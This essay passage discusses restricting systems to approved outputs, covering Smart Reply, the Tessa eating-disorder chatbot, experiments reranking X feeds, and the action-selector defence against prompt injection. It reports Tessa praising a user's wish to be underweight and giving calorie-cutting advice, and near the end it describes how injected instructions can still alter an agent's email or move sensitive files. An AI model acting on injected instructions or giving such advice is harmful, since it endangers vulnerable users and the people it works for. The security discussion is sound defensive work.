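Smart Reply, which Google launched in 2015 for its Inbox email app, picked three short replies to a message from thousands of approved ones, and the user could tap one to send it. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) write in *Smart Reply* that they did not let the underlying network write its own replies because it had learned from real emails. Its most likely reply might be "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone".

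The developers built the library from the few million sentences that people sent most often. First they merged sentences that differed only slightly in wording. Then they defined about 100 groups by meaning, such as "thanks", with three to five example replies for each. A program assigned other sentences with similar words to these groups and proposed new groups for sentences that fitted none of them. Finally, human raters judged whether each reply they saw belonged in its group, using the group's name and a few examples.

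This comes closer to vetting than the household and driving libraries did, but the raters judged what replies meant, not when they would be appropriate. A separate filter handled that more crudely, by deciding whether to offer any suggestions for a message. It let through about 11% of messages and was partly meant to hold back those on sensitive topics.

To choose a reply, the network estimated how likely a person would be to send each one. The program built replies word by word and dropped any partial reply that could not lead to an approved one, which is a form of masking. When it kept 16 partial replies at each step, it found the same best reply as a search of the whole library in 93% of cases. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that came closer to rounding. It turned messages and replies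 into vectors and searched for the reply whose vector best matched that of the message. This gave the same quality with a small fraction of the computation.

The best-known fault was in an early prototype, which suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that this was a very common reply in the training data, so the network defaulted to it when uncertain. The remedy was to lower the scores of replies that are common everywhere. Deleting "I love you" from the library would have been a mistake because it is a good answer to some messages, and Kannan and colleagues even give it as an example of the meanings they started with.

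Suppose the network gives "I love you" a probability of 3% after a message about a meeting and 4% after an average message, while "See you at ten" gets 1% and 0.05%. Ranking the replies by their probability after the meeting message puts "I love you" first. Dividing each reply's first number by its second gives 0.75 for "I love you" and 20 for "See you at ten", which puts "See you at ten" first.

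The prototype could also combine individually harmless replies into a poor set, such as three ways of suggesting a meeting tomorrow. The network was biased toward positive answers, so someone invited to a meeting could see three acceptances and no refusal. Kannan and colleagues therefore allowed only one reply per meaning. If the top two replies included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the program replaced the third with a refusal. Turning off these rules reduced the rate at which people tapped suggestions by about 7.5%.

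People used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from the mobile app. That shows they found it convenient, but not whether it changed what they said. Someone who would have declined an invitation in their own words may have tapped "Sure, I'll be there" instead. To find out, researchers would have to compare replies to similar messages with and without suggestions. A person also approved every reply before it was sent, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how well the same library of replies would work without human review.

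### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder, sent replies that its designers had written in advance, and nobody checked them before users saw them. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, assigned 700 women at high risk either to the chatbot or to a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, with a difference of 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. The chatbot also reduced overall eating disorder symptoms at three months but not at six, and it made no difference to depression or anxiety.

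The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group after three months, and 2.13 times as high after six. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had remained free of one, for example, the three-month figure would correspond to about 90% of the chatbot group.

The trial is good evidence that the program as a whole was better than waiting, but no group received generated replies, so it can't show that prewritten ones were safer.

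Some of Tessa's prewritten replies had already praised unhealthy answers. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and Tessa's replies to them. When Tessa asked when users had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" to recognize such a moment and that it wanted to make the user feel this good more often. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa suggested a pat on the back.

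Both replies would have suited most answers. The designers had approved them for the answers they expected, but Tessa used them for every answer. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and relied more on a program that classified the tone of a user's answer. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. But the change that made the reply to "Don't eat" safe in more situations also made it less useful where the user most needed a response. The new reply merely thanked the user for thinking about the question and still ignored the plan to stop eating.

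In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) decided to close its telephone helpline and promoted Tessa, a chatbot it had funded. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. NEDA took the chatbot offline less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

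Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature in 2022 that generated new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the association about it, and told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

The public evidence is too limited to show that the script was safe and the generated answers were dangerous. The timing supports that conclusion to some extent, and NEDA said that Tessa's designers would never have scripted such advice. But the evidence consists of a few screenshots, with no count of how many conversations went well or badly before and after the change. One earlier complaint was about a reply from October 2022, in which Tessa advised a user to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said that this reply was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written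 it.

The users may have changed as well. Chan and colleagues had excluded women who already had an eating disorder from the program they designed for the trial, but anyone could try the public chatbot, including people who might otherwise have called the helpline. Weight-loss advice that is ordinary for many adults can harm these people. A script vetted for women at risk would have needed a new review for this group, even if Cass had changed nothing.

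In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. They also doubt that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because a learned program judged the tone of an answer and so influenced the next reply. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. The case therefore doesn't show how safe a fully scripted chatbot would be, but it does show that people can keep relying on a restriction after someone has removed it.

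### Reordering permitted posts

A social media feed draws on a much larger set of permitted actions. The platform allows every post in the feed, and a ranking program decides which ones a person sees and in what order. The whole selection can have an effect even if each post does little, just as a sequence of approved actions can do damage that none of them would do alone.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they read. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

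The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three. After that, it showed one group fewer hostile posts and another group more, while each group's control participants kept their normal feeds. A total of 1,256 people completed the study. They rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the detailed results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

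| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Average change per person per day | 85.4 posts moved down | 10.9 posts inserted |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, in a survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

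Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two points with the change in American attitudes over roughly three years. But the intervals for the later survey come close to zero, so the lasting effect could be much smaller. The reordering also changed how angry and sad people felt while reading, but the survey afterwards showed no change in either emotion. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

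The group shown fewer hostile posts provides the better evidence that selection alone can influence people, because the extension only reordered their feeds. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News. In the other group, the extension also inserted posts from other participants' feeds. Even in the first group, many hostile posts moved so far down that people never reached them, which had the same effect for those readers as removing the posts.

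The researchers chose posts they expected to affect feelings towards the other party, so their experiment doesn't show that a program optimizing for clicks or reading time would have the same effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking in 2023. They randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the study after about seven weeks.

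Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, X's algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties. It also adds posts from accounts a person doesn't follow, so the study tested the effect of selecting posts from a wider pool as well as the effect of ordering them.

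Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that this was likely because the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and these users kept following the activists after returning to the chronological feed. They suggest this may help explain why an earlier study on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, detected no political effect.

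Restrictions are harder to test on a system that is already in use. If a designer compares people with and without a new restriction and finds no difference, the system may have been harmless, or its effects may already have become lasting. A test on people new to the system can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Software agents that pick from a list

For agents that send email or change files, the main reason to use a fixed list of actions is often security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or a file name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit the damage. In the strictest, the action-selector pattern, the model reads a request and picks one or more predefined actions, and the results never go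 back to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings.

An instruction hidden in the order data has no effect on the choice of action when the model never reads that data. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model recognizes attacks. Unlike rounding, it also doesn't need a good distance measure.

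The loss of usefulness is easiest to see with an assistant that manages files. If a user asks it to move all tax-related PDFs to a folder, it has to read the files to decide which ones are about tax, and the pattern forbids this. Programmers would have to build the search into a predefined command, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that this mostly gives up the advantage of using a language model.

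One version of the pattern, for a furniture shop, closely resembles the rounding scheme. Developers list requests that an honest customer might make. The program uses embeddings to find the listed request most similar to an incoming message, much as the household planner matched phrases to permitted steps, and executes that request if the two are similar enough. It blocks legitimate requests that resemble nothing on the list. An attacker may be able to manipulate the match, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that every listed request is safe to execute.

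Matching a customer's message to the nearest approved action can fail because embeddings handle negation poorly. The message "please don't cancel my order" could match the approved request to cancel. The program also has to check the customer's identity, or it could apply an approved action, such as returning a purchase, to someone else's order.

Other patterns relax the restriction to regain some usefulness. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses a sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a colleague, it commits to reading the calendar and writing one email. A hidden instruction in the calendar can't add a third action, but it can change the text of the email. With the file assistant, a plan that allows only searching for files and moving them could still let an attacker find sensitive documents and put them on a public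 drive.

A list of approved actions has a similar weakness if its entries contain blanks to fill in. The action-selector pattern allows templates, such as a database query in which the model supplies a name or a date. Someone can approve a template without examining every value that could go into it, so each blank needs its own limits.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base these conclusions on ten case studies of possible designs, not on records from systems in use. The security argument for the action-selector pattern follows from the design and doesn't need such records, but estimating the loss of usefulness does. A log of executed actions would not show this loss, because it would omit both the requests that the program blocked and those that customers never made after learning what the chatbot couldn't do. A shop could measure part of the loss by recording blocked requests and having people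 judge which were reasonable.
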